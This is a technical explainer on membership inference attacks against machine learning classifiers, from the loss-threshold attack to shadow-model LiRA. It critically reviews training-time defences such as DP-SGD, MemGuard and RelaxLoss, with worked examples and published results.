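# Training-time defences against membership inference that reshape the loss distribution, and what they cost in test accuracy

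## How does a model's loss reveal which records it was trained on?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training set. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's file, and some access to the model, but doesn't know whether the record is a member (in the training set) or a non-member (outside it). *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning and gave the usual example of why membership can matter. If a clinical model's training data come from patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis.

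Researchers disagree about how often membership inference threatens privacy outside the laboratory. The US standards body NIST and the British data protection regulator, the ICO, both treat it as a possible breach of confidentiality. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that an inference threatens someone only if it is close to certain and discloses something new, and that published attacks on realistic models do not meet those conditions. Most auditors use the attack only as a proxy for wider leakage, because a model that reveals membership may also reveal other information about its training data.

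### Losses on seen and unseen records

A classifier takes a record and returns a probability for each class. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.05. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 3.00 at 0.05, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

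Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) in many small steps, each of which lowers the average loss on a batch of training records, or members. Each member is used many times, and large networks can fit all of them, including oddities and wrong labels. Member losses can therefore keep falling towards zero well after the model has learned the general pattern. The model is never adjusted to fit non-members, so their losses fall only to the extent that patterns learned from members also apply to them. The loss on an ordinary cat photograph falls most of the way, while the loss on a cat seen from a strange angle may hardly fall.

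The resulting gap in loss can be large even when the model predicts non-members accurately. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The average loss was 0.0032 on members and 0.2272 on non-members, or 71 times higher, while accuracy was 99.94% on members and 93.63% on non-members. Accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether the model gave the true class a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, but the loss is lower at 0.999, so an attacker can use it to tell the two predictions apart.

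### The membership game and the loss-threshold attack

Researchers measure an attack with a game that Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) set out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. In the version now common, a referee trains a model on records drawn from some population, then tosses a coin. On heads the referee picks a random record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its true label and has to guess how the coin fell. To do so, the attacker may query the model and draw further records from the population. Because members and non-members come from the same population, the attacker can beat chance only by learning something from the model.

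The simplest strategy is the loss-threshold attack. The attacker queries the model once with a record, computes the loss, and calls the record a member of the training set if the loss is below a fixed value, which is the same for every record. Yeom and colleagues used the average training loss as that value because developers often publish it. The following example applies the attack to ten invented records.

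| Record | Status | Probability of true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | member | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | member | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C | member | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| D | member | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| E | member | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| F | non-member | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| G | non-member | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| H | non-member | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I | non-member | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| J | non-member | 0.05 | 3.00 |

If the attacker sets the threshold at the average member loss, 0.16, they label A, B, C, D and F as members. They correctly label four of the five real members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and mislabel one of the five non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. The attack advantage is TPR minus FPR, here 0.6. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1.

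On real data, Yeom and colleagues identified more than 99% of members with this one-query method. Its precision, the share of accused records that were members, was lower. It was 69% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes), and barely better than a coin toss on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where models generalise very well. With as many non-members as members in the test, 69% precision means the attacker also accused roughly 44% of the non-members. They also proved that, for a bounded loss, a simple attack's advantage is proportional to the gap between the average losses on members and non-members.

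### Shadow models and LiRA

Record F has the lowest loss in the table, but it is a non-member. It is an easy record that a model would get right with or without having trained on it. Real datasets are full of such records, and they make the threshold attack unreliable at the lowest losses, where the evidence of membership seems strongest. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports that among the 1% of CIFAR-10 records with the lowest losses, "member" was the right answer only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, "non-member" was right every time. A single loss threshold is therefore a decent way to show that a record was absent from the training data, but a poor way to show that it was present.

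The attacker needs to know how low the loss on a particular record would be if the model had never trained on it. To estimate this, the attacker can train shadow models, which imitate the target and use similar data, but whose training records the attacker knows. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the technique, labelled the outputs of many shadow models "in" or "out", according to whether the record was in the model's training data, and trained a second classifier to tell the two apart. Their attack had a median accuracy of 94% against models trained on 10,000 shopping records with Google's commercial training service, and 74% against those trained with Amazon's.

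Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses shadow models to estimate, for each record, the losses to expect from models that trained on it and from models that didn't. It then compares how likely the target model's loss on that record is under each estimate.

1. The attacker draws many random datasets from the population and trains a shadow model on each, arranging that half of the datasets contain the record and half do not.
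2. The attacker queries every shadow model on the record and converts the probability p of the true class into a score, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.95 gives 2.9. Raw losses and probabilities pile up at one end of their range, whereas these scores form something close to a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian (a bell curve with its own mean and variance) to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
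4. The attacker queries the target model, computes the same score, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. The larger the ratio, the stronger the case for membership.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified hypotheses finds more true positives at a given false positive rate than the likelihood ratio test. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it compares the probabilities of a single score rather than those of the entire model.

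Suppose that shadow models score record C around 0 when trained without it and around 4 when trained with it, and that they score record F around 5.5 without it and around 6 with it, all with a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives C a probability of 0.95, which is a score of 2.9. That score is about 44 times as likely if C was in the training data, which is strong evidence of membership. The target gives F a probability of 0.996, which is a score of 5.5. The likelihood ratio for F is about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. C's loss is more than ten times F's, so no single loss threshold could flag C as a member without also flagging F. Comparing each record's score with its own two distributions in effect gives each record its own threshold.

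The attack takes a lot of compute, but the same shadow models can be used for every record in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for most of their experiments, at about six minutes each for CIFAR-10. An offline variant uses only shadow models trained without the record and tests whether the target model's score for the record is surprisingly high for a non-member. In their tests, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack at an FPR of 0.1%.

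### What the measures of success hide

Papers report attack success in three main ways, and a defence can look excellent by one measure and poor by another. Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members; in the ten-record example it is 80%. Because accuracy averages over everyone, it can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues describe two hypothetical attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, which is a serious privacy breach for the people it identifies. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, which is so close to chance that the attack is useless.

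The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The member has the lower loss in 19 of the table's 25 member and non-member pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Yet an attacker who allowed no false positives could identify no members, because F, a non-member, has the lowest loss. The AUC includes performance at every false positive rate (FPR), even those too high for an attacker to act on the result. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jebreel and Sánchez, the global threshold had a better AUC than offline LiRA, 0.60 against 0.56, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0.1% of members and offline LiRA found 3.3%. AUCs from different papers are also hard to compare. For a loss threshold on ordinary CIFAR-10 training, Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, measured 0.84, with a different network and a fifth of the data for training. A defence's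 AUC therefore means little without the AUC of an undefended model from the same experiment.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a third measure, the TPR at a low FPR, which is the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging, say, one non-member in a thousand. On their CIFAR-10 models, LiRA and the loss threshold had similar accuracy, at 63.8% and 59.4%, but at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the loss threshold found 0.0%. Jebreel and Sánchez reproduced this gap in 2026, with LiRA finding 10.3% of members and the loss threshold finding 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

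This measure doesn't account for how common members are among the attacker's candidates. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, an accusation is right 99% of the time if half of the candidates are members, but only about half the time if one in a hundred is. The measure also covers the whole dataset, so it can hide the exposure of individual records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a contrived defence that publishes whether one chosen person was in the training set and protects everyone else perfectly. In a large enough dataset, that person's exposure has almost no effect on the TPR. The paper therefore measures leakage on canaries, which are records inserted to stand in for the most exposed ones.

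### Where a defence can act

The main defence that comes with a proof is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in the form given in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). At each step, ordinary training updates the weights using the average gradient of a batch of records (a gradient is the direction in which the weights should move to lower the loss). DP-SGD first clips each record's gradient to a maximum length, which limits how far any record can move the weights, and then adds enough random Gaussian noise to mask any one record's contribution. A running account of all the steps gives a privacy budget, ε. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for failure. Yeom and colleagues showed that when δ is zero, no attack's advantage can exceed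 e^ε − 1. This limit is 0.11 when ε is 0.1, but it passes 1 when ε is above 0.69 and then gives no guarantee. Budgets as small as 1 require so much noise that accuracy suffers on many tasks, as Aerni and colleagues note, and this loss of accuracy has driven the search for defences without a proof.

Some of those defences leave training alone and alter what the model returns afterwards. The best known is *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019). The defender trains a membership classifier, then makes a small change to the model's probabilities before the user sees them, chosen so that the classifier can do no better than guess. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged, and the model needs no retraining. But the model itself still behaves differently on members. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes attackers who ignore the probabilities and check,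 for instance, how well the predicted label survives noise in the input. MemGuard gave no protection against them. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticises the original tests of MemGuard for leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence.

An attacker who holds the weights can defeat an output-time defence even more easily, by running the model without the step that adds the noise. Training-time defences do not have this weakness, because they change the weights themselves, so anyone with a copy of the model will compute the altered losses. Changing the losses also thwarts more than the simplest attack. LiRA's score is a function of the same true-class probability as the loss, and Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* that many other attacks rely on it too.

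Whether the weights reveal more about membership than the loss does is less settled. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so access to the weights adds nothing. Chen and colleagues based RelaxLoss, their training-time defence against attackers with full access to the model, on that result. However, the proof assumes that the probability of training producing particular weights depends only on their training loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that this assumption fails for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where the gradient and curvature of the loss around the final weights also matter. They used those extra terms to derive an attack that beat the leading loss-based attacks in simple settings. Jebreel and Sánchez consider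 such gains marginal in practice and the final loss still the strongest single signal, but a defence that equalises the losses may still leave some membership information in the weights.

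## Why should changing the mean or spread of training losses weaken an attack?

Two theorems already mentioned support reshaping losses. The first shows that a gap in average loss between members and non-members is enough for an attack, and the second shows that, under an assumption about training, the best attack needs only the loss. Together they suggest that making the two loss distributions more alike weakens both the crudest attack and the best one. Designers of later defences also argued that a wider spread of member losses helps, but this argument is weaker, and at low false positive rates a wider spread can help the attacker instead.

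### A gap in average loss is enough

Yeom and colleagues proved the first result with a deliberately simple attacker. Suppose that no record's loss can exceed some bound B. The attacker queries the model, computes the loss ℓ, and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. Over many non-members, the share of "non-member" answers is their mean loss divided by B. Over many members, it is the mean member loss divided by B. The attack advantage is the difference between the two:

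Adv = (mean non-member loss − mean member loss) / B

This attacker needs no shadow models and no knowledge of the shape of either distribution. If the loss counts errors (0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one), B is 1 and the advantage equals the accuracy gap. For example, Chen and colleagues trained an undefended CIFAR-10 network that classified 100% of members and 70.5% of unseen records correctly, which gives the attacker an advantage of 0.295.

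Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the theorem covers it only if the attacker caps it, and a high cap weakens the result. With losses capped at 10, a gap of 1 in the means yields an advantage of only 0.1. The larger limitation is that the theorem shows that a gap leaks membership, but not that closing the gap prevents leakage. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training algorithm that leaks membership with almost no gap. For every member, it adds inputs and labels generated with a secret key. The resulting model generalises about as well as a normal one, but anyone with the key can query those inputs and identify the members almost perfectly. The construction needs a trainer who colludes with the attacker, so it doesn't realistically model accidental leakage. It does show that closing the gap in average loss is necessary for a defence but not sufficient.

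### When the loss is all the attacker needs

Sablayrolles and colleagues worked out what the best attacker would do with full access to the weights. To do so they needed a description of the randomness in training, and they assumed that the probability of ending up with weights θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on the members) / T)

The probability that training produces a given set of weights depends only on their training loss, and a lower loss makes them more likely. The temperature T sets how random training is. As T approaches zero, training always finds the weights with the lowest loss.

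The attacker then compares two hypotheses, that a record z was in the training set and that it was not. For an attacker who knows the rest of the training set, the derivation has three steps.

1. The other members contribute the same factor under both hypotheses, so their losses cancel.
2. What remains is exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), divided by the average of that same expression over models trained without z.
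3. The logarithm of this ratio is (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T, where τ(z) is −T times the logarithm of the average in step 2.

τ(z) is roughly the expected loss on z for a model that wasn't trained on it. If z is equally likely beforehand to be a member or a non-member, the attacker should answer "member" when the model's loss on z is below τ(z). An attacker who doesn't know the other members has to average over the possible sets of them, but the calculation still depends on the model's weights only through the loss on z.

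The threshold τ(z) can vary between records, from low for an ordinary photograph to high for a strange one. The loss-threshold attack uses a constant instead. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that this made little difference on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the attack's accuracy was 77.1% with a constant threshold and 77.6% with per-record thresholds. Chen and colleagues therefore used a constant threshold to test RelaxLoss, since per-record thresholds need more compute for little or no gain. But comparing accuracy alone can miss the advantage of per-record thresholds at a low FPR. When Carlini and colleagues reran the per-record attack on their own CIFAR-10 models, it was about three percentage points less accurate than the constant threshold, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 1.7% of members, while the constant threshold identified none.

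The same theory also gives defenders a condition that limits leakage. Suppose the model's loss on a record is at most ε below the average loss on that record among models trained without it. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that the attacker's probability that the record was in the training set can then exceed its starting value by at most ε/(4T), apart from a small allowance for failure. This is good reason to expect higher member losses to reduce leakage. However, the condition applies to each record separately, whereas the defences mostly control averages over many records, and nobody can measure T directly in a real network.

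All of this depends on the exponential form of the assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further validation, and Suri and colleagues showed that it fails for ordinary training. The form fits Langevin dynamics, a procedure in which the steps shrink towards zero and the trainer adds Gaussian noise of a matching size. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and its noise comes from the random choice of batches and so depends on the curvature of the loss.

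The attack adds two main terms to the loss. One measures how far the record would shift the weights, and the other measures how well that shift lines up with the influence of the remaining training data. On a small dataset of shopping records, these two terms alone gave an AUC of 0.779, and adding the loss raised it only to 0.791. But the attacker must know every other training record, and the attack gets much worse without that knowledge. It also requires heavy curvature calculations, so the experiments used very small networks. LiRA had the better AUC on one of the three main datasets. For attackers who know less, the loss alone remains a reasonable approximation.

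### A ceiling on the attacker's AUC

An attacker who uses only the loss and applies the same rule to every record must decide whether each loss came from the distribution of member losses or the distribution of non-member losses. Chen and colleagues measure how far apart these distributions are with the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one set of loss values. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

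An attacker effectively picks a set of loss values to label "member". The TPR is the probability that a member's loss falls in that set, and the FPR is the same probability for a non-member. The TPR therefore cannot exceed the FPR by more than TV, which makes TV a ceiling on the attack advantage. Averaging the highest permitted TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1 gives a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

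Whatever the shape of the distributions, the AUC can be at most 0.875 when the TV is 0.5, and at most 0.595 when the TV is 0.1.

To connect TV with means and variances, Chen and colleagues use a second measure of separation, the Hellinger distance H. TV is at most √2 × H, and H has an exact formula if both distributions are Gaussian. Write μ_S and σ_S for the mean and standard deviation of member losses, and μ_D and σ_D for those of non-member losses. Then

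H² = 1 − √(2σ_Sσ_D / (σ_S² + σ_D²)) × exp(−(μ_S − μ_D)² / (4(σ_S² + σ_D²)))

As the means approach each other, the exponential rises towards 1 and H falls. Member losses normally have the smaller spread, so increasing σ_S brings the two spreads closer together. This raises the square root, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the spreads are equal, and slightly raises the exponential. According to Chen and colleagues, the square root accounts for most of the improvement under RelaxLoss, which holds the average training loss near a chosen target above zero. If σ_S grew well beyond σ_D, the square root would fall again, so even on this argument the defender should match the spreads rather than make σ_S as large as possible.

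The ceiling can fall more than the attack's actual success does. With a mean gap of 1 and a σ_D of 1, raising σ_S from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the ceiling on the AUC from 0.996 to 0.90, but lowers the actual AUC of a loss threshold only from 0.83 to 0.78.

Experiments suggest that greater spread weakens the attack, but they don't isolate the effect of spread. Across CIFAR-10 models trained with various defences, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between the variance of member losses and the attack AUC. Those defences can change the average loss as well as the variance. RelaxLoss changes both, and the AUC of a loss-threshold attack fell from 0.84 without it to 0.67 with a target loss of 0.5 and 0.57 with a target of 1.0.

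### When a wider spread helps the attacker

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, make the argument about spread more directly. Their defence changes the loss function so that ordinary training produces more varied member losses. To justify it, they calculate the advantage of a loss-threshold attack when both distributions are Gaussian. Let a be the FPR that the attacker accepts, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The attacker has to place the threshold at μ_D + Φ⁻¹(a)σ_D, so that a fraction a of non-members falls below it. Subtracting a from the share of members below the same threshold gives

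Adv = Φ((Φ⁻¹(a)σ_D + μ_D − μ_S) / σ_S) − a

Liu and colleagues infer that increasing σ_S can help reduce the advantage, and they attach no condition on a. But σ_S is the denominator of a fraction whose numerator, the threshold minus the member mean, can be positive or negative. If the threshold is above the member mean, most members fall below the threshold, and a wider spread moves some of them above it. If the threshold is below the member mean, most members are above the threshold, and a wider spread moves more of them below it, where the attack can identify them.

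With a mean gap of 1 and a σ_D of 1, as before, the formula gives these results:

| False positive rate | Threshold relative to member mean | TPR when σ_S = 0.3 | TPR when σ_S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.48 above | 94.4% | 72.4% |
| 10% | 0.28 below | 17.4% | 36.2% |
| 1% | 1.33 below | 0.0005% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.09 below | about 0% | 0.45% |

At an FPR of 30%, the wider spread cuts the advantage from about 0.64 to 0.42, as Liu and colleagues would expect, but at an FPR of 0.1% it raises the TPR from almost zero to 0.45%. The effect changes sign at an FPR of about 16%, where the threshold equals the member mean and the attacker finds half of the members whatever the spread. At an FPR of 0.1%, a wider spread would help the defender only if the gap between the means exceeded 3.09 times σ_D. Liu and colleagues remark that attackers should keep the FPR small, but their inference that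 a wider spread weakens the attack is least reliable at small FPRs.

This reversal follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it fits the behaviour of undefended models. With σ_S at 0.3, the threshold attack does worse than random guessing at any FPR below about 8%, because non-member losses are more widely spread and make up most of the very lowest losses. Carlini and colleagues observed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where a loss threshold was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. A defence that spreads out the member losses may remove this weakness in the attack.

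The jump from zero to 0.45% exaggerates the harm, because a single threshold is a bad strategy when σ_S is small. An attacker who knew both Gaussians would label as members only the records whose losses fall in a narrow band near the member mean. At an FPR of 0.1%, this attacker would find 0.58% of members with σ_S at 0.3 and 0.50% with σ_S at 0.8, so the wider spread would help the defender slightly. But if σ_S rose to 1, the best attack would find 1.8%, even though the Hellinger distance would be smaller than before. A defence can therefore lower the ceiling on the AUC while making the attacker's most confident guesses more successful.

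Closing the gap between the means is a safer goal because, in the formula, a smaller gap reduces the threshold attack's TPR at every FPR. If the gap in the example shrank to 0.5 with σ_S at 0.8, the attack would find only 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing.

### Real losses are not Gaussian

The Hellinger formula and the advantage formula both assume that losses follow a Gaussian distribution. Chen and colleagues call this a typical assumption and cite two earlier works for it, but neither gives it much support. In one, by Yeom and colleagues, the Gaussian describes a regression model's signed errors (the true value minus the predicted one). Those errors centre on zero and the loss is their square, so a larger spread of errors on members means a higher average loss on members. The paper's theorem therefore doesn't separate the effect of spread from that of the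 mean. Liu and colleagues cite the same theorem but describe its error spreads as loss variances.

The other work is *DivideMix* (2020), a method for training on data with some wrong labels. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses on training records to separate the correctly labelled from the mislabelled. This differs from assuming one Gaussian for all members and another for all non-members. For the same task, *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) found that a mixture of beta distributions fitted the losses better than Gaussians did, because it captured their skew towards zero. LiRA uses a rescaled score instead of the raw loss because of this skew.

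Cross-entropy cannot be negative, and on a well-trained model most losses lie close to zero, with a long tail of higher ones. The Gaussian example allows negative losses. Its threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is 2.09 below the member mean, so a member mean of 1.0 would put the threshold at an impossible loss of −1.09. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts for real models. The TV ceiling doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, and neither does the point that moving members across a threshold can help or hurt, depending on which side they start from.

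Skewed losses also make variance a poor measure of protection. Suppose 99 out of every 100 members have a loss of 0.01 and the other has a loss of 10. The standard deviation is about 1, whereas it would be zero if every member had a loss of 0.01. Yet an attacker who labels every example with a loss below 0.05 as a member still finds 99% of the members.

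## How does RelaxLoss hold the training loss at a chosen level?

RelaxLoss controls the average loss on members rather than the shape of the loss distribution. The defender chooses a target α above zero, at a level the model can more easily reach on records it hasn't seen, and training holds the average loss near it. Chen and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR 2022, considered working directly on the member and non-member loss distributions, but judged this impractical because a defender would need many extra held-out records to estimate the non-member distribution.

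### The algorithm

For each batch, the trainer computes the average cross-entropy loss as usual and compares it with α. The next step depends on the result and on whether the current epoch (a full pass through the training data) is odd or even.

1. If the batch loss is at or above α, the trainer takes an ordinary gradient descent step, which lowers the loss.
2. If the batch loss is below α and the epoch is even, the trainer takes a gradient ascent step. This uses the same gradient and learning rate but moves the weights the opposite way, so the loss rises.
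3. If the batch loss is below α and the epoch is odd, the trainer applies "posterior flattening", which evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

Early in training, almost every batch has an average loss above α, so the model learns normally. Later, the average loss hovers around α. The trainer compares only the batch average with α, not the loss of each record. If α is 0.5 and four records have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2, their average is 0.4. In an even epoch, the trainer then takes an ascent step on the whole batch, including the record that already has a loss of 1.2.

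Raising the loss can reduce accuracy, and flattening is meant to prevent this. Suppose a ten-class model gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.4 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.0125 for each of the other eight classes. The loss is 0.92 and the prediction, "dog", is wrong. Flattening creates a soft label that keeps the 0.4 for "cat" and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the nine wrong classes, giving each 0.067. The trainer then takes a descent step towards this label, which lowers the score for "dog" and slightly raises the scores for the other eight wrong classes, but does not directly change the score for "cat". A model that matched the soft label exactly would predict "cat" by a wide margin, and its loss on the photograph would still be 0.92.

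This works only if the true class has more than an equal share of the probability. An equal share is 0.1 with ten classes but 0.01 with a hundred, so α can be much higher when there are more classes. Chen and colleagues used a target of 3 for one CIFAR-100 network. A loss of 3 means a true-class probability of about 0.05, but if the other 99 classes share the rest equally, each gets less than 0.01 and the prediction is still correct. Such a model's accuracy would be far higher than the probabilities it assigns to its predictions.

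Chen and colleagues describe α as the method's single setting, but they also varied the flattening rule between datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they flattened only the records the model misclassified. On two datasets of hospital and shopping records, they capped the true class's entry in the soft label at 0.3, which corresponds to a loss of at least 1.2, so flattening can also raise losses on those datasets. The soft labels reuse probabilities already computed during training, so RelaxLoss adds almost no computation.

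### Flooding, an earlier method with the same ascent step

The idea of reversing the gradient below a floor predates RelaxLoss, although Chen and colleagues don't cite it. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, called it flooding and used it to improve test accuracy, not privacy. They wanted to prevent the overconfidence that sets in as the training loss approaches zero. Flooding replaces the training loss J with

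|J − b| + b

where b is the flood level. Above b this expression equals J. Below b it equals 2b − J, so a descent step on it raises J. The change takes one line of code.

In even epochs RelaxLoss follows the same rule with b set to α. Unlike flooding, it flattens in odd epochs and usually uses a higher level. On standard image datasets, Ishida and colleagues tried flood levels from 0 to 0.10, and the best level often left training accuracy at 100%. Chen and colleagues selected targets from 0.2 to 3, and at the higher ones the model no longer classifies every member correctly. With a target of 1 on CIFAR-10, one network's training accuracy fell from 100% to 87.0%.

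Flooding raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.05% to 89.61% when Ishida and colleagues combined it with data augmentation and a decaying learning rate. Without those additions, it made no real difference (75.38% and 75.31%). They suggested that the weights take a random walk at the flood level until they reach a flatter region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Models in such regions often do better on unseen data.

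*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a more exact account. If training takes an ascent step from weights θ and then a descent step, both with learning rate η, it ends at

θ − η[∇L(θ + η∇L(θ)) − ∇L(θ)]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The two steps nearly cancel, and what remains is a small move that tends to shorten the gradient, so the walk isn't purely random. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but in an experiment with ordinary batches the gradient also began to shrink once the loss neared the flood level. The same mechanism could operate in RelaxLoss's even epochs. It might account for some of the accuracy gains that Chen and colleagues report, which they themselves find hard to explain.

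*Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (Holland and Nakatani, 2023) points out that flooding sets only the mean of the training losses. Its alternative chooses between ascent and descent separately for each record, so that individual losses cluster around the threshold. AdaFlood gives each record its own level, based on its difficulty as measured by an auxiliary model. These methods aim to improve generalisation, but separate levels are closer to the theory of Sablayrolles and colleagues, in which each record's loss should stay near the loss expected from a model that never trained on it. Clustering the losses also conflicts with the other half of Chen and colleagues' case for RelaxLoss, that a wide spread of member losses protects privacy.

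### Does gradient ascent widen the spread?

Let ℓ be a member's loss before an ascent step and Δℓ the change that the step causes. The variance afterwards is

Var(ℓ + Δℓ) = Var(ℓ) + Var(Δℓ) + 2 Cov(ℓ, Δℓ)

If higher losses also rise faster, the covariance is positive and the variance must increase. Chen and colleagues expect higher losses to rise faster because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as a prediction approaches the true label. The true-class probability is only 0.01 short of 1 at a loss of 0.01, but 0.78 short at a loss of 1.5, so the gradient is much smaller at the lower loss.

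However, the trainer moves the weights along the average gradient of the batch, not along each record's own. In a batch of B records with gradients g₁ to g_B, the loss on record i changes by roughly

Δℓᵢ ≈ (η/B) × (‖gᵢ‖² + the sum of gᵢ·gⱼ over the other records j)

The first term depends on the record's own gradient, and the sum depends on how closely the other gradients align with it. To conclude that Δℓ rises in proportion to ‖gᵢ‖², Chen and colleagues assume that all gradients in a batch have the same length, that no two are more than 90 degrees apart, and that the total alignment is the same for every record and batch.

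Taken literally, these assumptions undercut the argument. If gradient length and total alignment are the same for every record in a batch, every loss rises by the same amount and the spread within the batch does not change. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that records with higher losses have gradients with a larger component along the batch's average gradient. This is plausible but has to be measured.

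Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured the angles between the gradients of pairs of examples during ordinary training. Gradients within a class stayed well aligned until overfitting began, then their alignment fell towards zero. The variance argument still holds at zero alignment, because each record's own ‖gᵢ‖² still contributes. Opposing gradients are a bigger problem for it, because ascent on the batch could then lower the loss of a record whose loss is already high. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) reports that examples with opposing effects are widespread and strongly influence training.

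The theorem also covers only ascent steps, while a model held near α takes descent steps too. In a descent step the covariance term changes sign, so the same pattern that widens the spread of losses during ascent tends to narrow it during descent. The higher average loss probably accounts for part of the extra spread, because losses close to zero have little room to vary.

A small independent experiment shows how the quantities change together. The GitHub user TinfoilHat0 re-implemented Chen and colleagues' method, trained one CIFAR-10 model at each setting, and attacked each model using the average training loss as the threshold.

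| Training | Member loss: mean (variance) | Non-member loss: mean (variance) | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0007 (0.000003) | 0.75 (4.54) | 62.7% | 84.1% |
| RelaxLoss, α = 0.5 | 0.46 (0.35) | 0.72 (0.77) | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| RelaxLoss, α = 1.0 | 0.97 (0.61) | 1.07 (0.70) | 52.2% | 79.6% |

The variance of member losses rises, as Chen and colleagues predict, but the variance of non-member losses falls by much more. The gap between the mean member and non-member losses also shrinks, from 0.75 to 0.26 and then to 0.10. Because the variance and the gap change together, the correlation of −0.85 between member-loss variance and attack AUC does not show that variance is the cause. Isolating the effect of variance would require changing it while keeping the gap fixed, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

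In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), RelaxLoss made the member and non-member loss distributions overlap more. A score for the difference between them fell from 0.87 to 0.14 when a larger CIFAR-10 network was trained with a target loss of 1.0.

### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested RelaxLoss on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CH-MNIST (images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer), Texas100 (hospital records) and Purchase100 (shopping histories). They trained seven target models: a ResNet-20 and a VGG-11 on each CIFAR dataset, and one network on each of the others. They split every dataset into five equal parts so that the target model, the shadow models and the defences that need a surrogate attacker had separate data. This left only 12,000 training images for each CIFAR model, and by default they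 used no data augmentation. The undefended models were therefore weak, and improvements on them may not hold for better-trained models.

The attacks used the loss, the model's output probabilities or the size of its gradients. For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues considered only the values of α that did not reduce a model's test accuracy, and chose the one that gave that model the lowest average attack AUC.

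| Model | Chosen α | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, RelaxLoss | Training accuracy, RelaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.4 | 73.8% | 74.4% | 99.5% |
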